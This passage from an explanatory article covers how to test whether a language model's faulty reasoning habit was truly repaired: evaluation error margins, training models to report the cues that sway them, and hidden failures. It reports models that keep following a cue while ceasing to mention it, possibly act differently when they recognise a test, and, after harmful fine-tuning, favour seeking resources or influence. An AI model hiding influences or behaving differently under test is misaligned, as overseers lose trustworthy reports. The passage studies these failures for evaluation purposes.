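In a real example with 164 programming problems from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), pairing reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 to 8 points. Averaging several answers to each problem as well reduced it to between 2 and 4 points. Repeated answers also help detect changes on individual questions. In Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama versions, scoring a single answer per question missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did show were unreliable.

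However, answers to rewordings of the same question are not independent. If a test asks about 20 countries in five wordings each, and the wordings for a country always succeed or fail together, the 100 answers carry only as much information as 20. At a score of 50 percent, the margin of error would be 22 points instead of 10. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for related questions.

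*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) bases the size of a test on the smallest change it would detect 80 percent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. If A's results are typical, that is about 9.4 points with 100 questions and 4.7 with 400. A report of "no change" also needs to state how large a change the test could have missed. For example, A's score dropped from 95 to 94 on capitals where the habit gives the right answer, but the true loss could easily be three or four points.

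### Can the model report its own pattern?

Asking the model why it answered "Sydney" would be much easier than running all these tests. If the model attributes its answer to something in the prompt, researchers can check that explanation by removing that part of the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. In several experiments from 2026, researchers trained models to give explanations that pass this check.

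In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for written reasoning that lets a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. For example, they add the remark "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question. The second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what its answer would have been without the remark. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to reveal the remark's influence, and training favours the new version.

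On one set of logic questions, the second model detected 12 percent of influenced answers before the training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent. The benefit extended to some kinds of cue that the training didn't include, but not to all. Hase and Potts combined the detection and false-alarm rates in a single score, which training raised from 34 to 72 percent for cues that argued for an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent for cues that argued against one. When they trained and tested on more general changes, such as asking about a different subject, predictions improved by only about two points. The trained model may also follow cues as much as before, since the training rewards it for revealing their influence, not for resisting it.

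Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used a wider range of behaviours from ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. It had been relying on the names instead of the calculation, the kind of faulty reasoning pattern a repair might target.

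The researchers trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour, then tested them on hints, which the training had not targeted. The table shows how often each model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer.

| Model | User's opinion: it would | User's opinion: it wouldn't | Exam hint: it would | Exam hint: it wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
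| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |

The training helped both models, but the smaller one still gave many false alarms on exam hints and the larger one missed most of the real influences. Open-ended explanations were less reliable. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to give them said the user's opinion had influenced its answer in 84 percent of cases where it had and 82 percent where it hadn't. In a separate test of yes-or-no predictions, a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

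In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained models to end each answer by naming any supplied information the answer depended on. They scored these statements by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on information that did and didn't affect the answer, so guessing would score 50 percent. Eleven leading models scored at most 66 percent when the information was a user's suggestion. Training raised the scores of four smaller open models from 49–80 percent to 85–90 percent.

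Transfer again depended on the variety of the training data. After training on four kinds of information, Qwen3-8B improved from 51 to 75 percent on notes attached to the question, a kind it had not seen in training. It hardly improved on notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. When it was trained only on users' suggestions, its score on information from software tools fell from 72 to 53 percent.

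Another difficulty is that a model that learned to explain its behaviour before a repair may still describe the old behaviour afterwards. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this need not happen. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised changes in that behaviour, but the behaviour still shifted somewhat. On questions about hints where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 percent of the time. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Each model was trained and tested on a single kind of task, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other tasks.

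These reports are most useful for suggesting what to test when checking a repair. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. The methods also mostly concern something in the prompt. A developer can delete a mention of the Opera House from the prompt, but not what the model has learned about Sydney's fame.

### What a passing score can hide

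A model may stop mentioning a cue while still following it, as happened after some consistency training, so the test has to measure answers rather than explanations. The answers may also depend on whether the model reasons first. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful, then asked whether it would seek resources or influence beyond what its task required. Its answers were about as good as those of a copy trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but the share of good answers was 30 points lower when reasoning was off. A developer should therefore ask about Turkey's capital with reasoning on and off, because reasoning might correct the model's first answer without removing the habit that produced it.

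A pattern can also return after further training. To test for this, He and colleagues trained repaired models on more examples of the unwanted behaviour and, separately, on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Their own repair method, PEARL, starts some practice answers partway through a bad response so that the model learns to recover. Its repairs lasted best in most settings. But on Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning was better than PEARL at resisting a large amount of renewed training in hint-following.

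Edited facts can disappear in the same way. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that a model that loses an edit often gives a more common word of the same kind rather than its original answer. A test for relapse should therefore count every wrong capital, not just "Sydney". The developer could train a copy of the repaired model on unrelated text and repeat the whole test plan.

Some prompts can bring a pattern back without any training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a weight edit that suppressed a model's malicious tendencies, but the model showed them again when the prompt encouraged them. A test about capitals could include prompts full of praise for Istanbul.

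A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. Kaplan found similar results for the questions that looked most like tests and the others, but couldn't rule out an effect. Placing some questions inside ordinary work, such as planning a diplomat's visit to Turkey, would reduce this risk. It would also show whether the model uses its corrected knowledge when nobody asks for the capital directly.

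Examining a model's internals can help show whether a repair removed a mechanism or only weakened its effect. Gupta and colleagues already knew of a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. After consistency training, they reset these heads to their values without the cue, which corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors caused by cues. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 percent. The models therefore still used the old circuit, although they followed the trained cue less.

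Internal readings can also show a change that doesn't appear in the answers. In Kaplan's experiment, the readings shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, while the answers given after reasoning stayed the same. But such tools don't always help. Karvonen and colleagues gave a model three tools for interpreting another model's internal vectors, and none helped it predict which prompt edits would change that other model's behaviour.

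For the capitals, a developer could compare how strongly the model favours Istanbul over Ankara at each layer before and after the repair. If the repaired model still favours Istanbul in its middle layers and switches to Ankara near the end, the repair may be overriding the pattern instead of removing it. That would justify checking more carefully for relapse, but it wouldn't prove that the repair had failed, because OLMo-2 13B made the same kind of switch without any repair.
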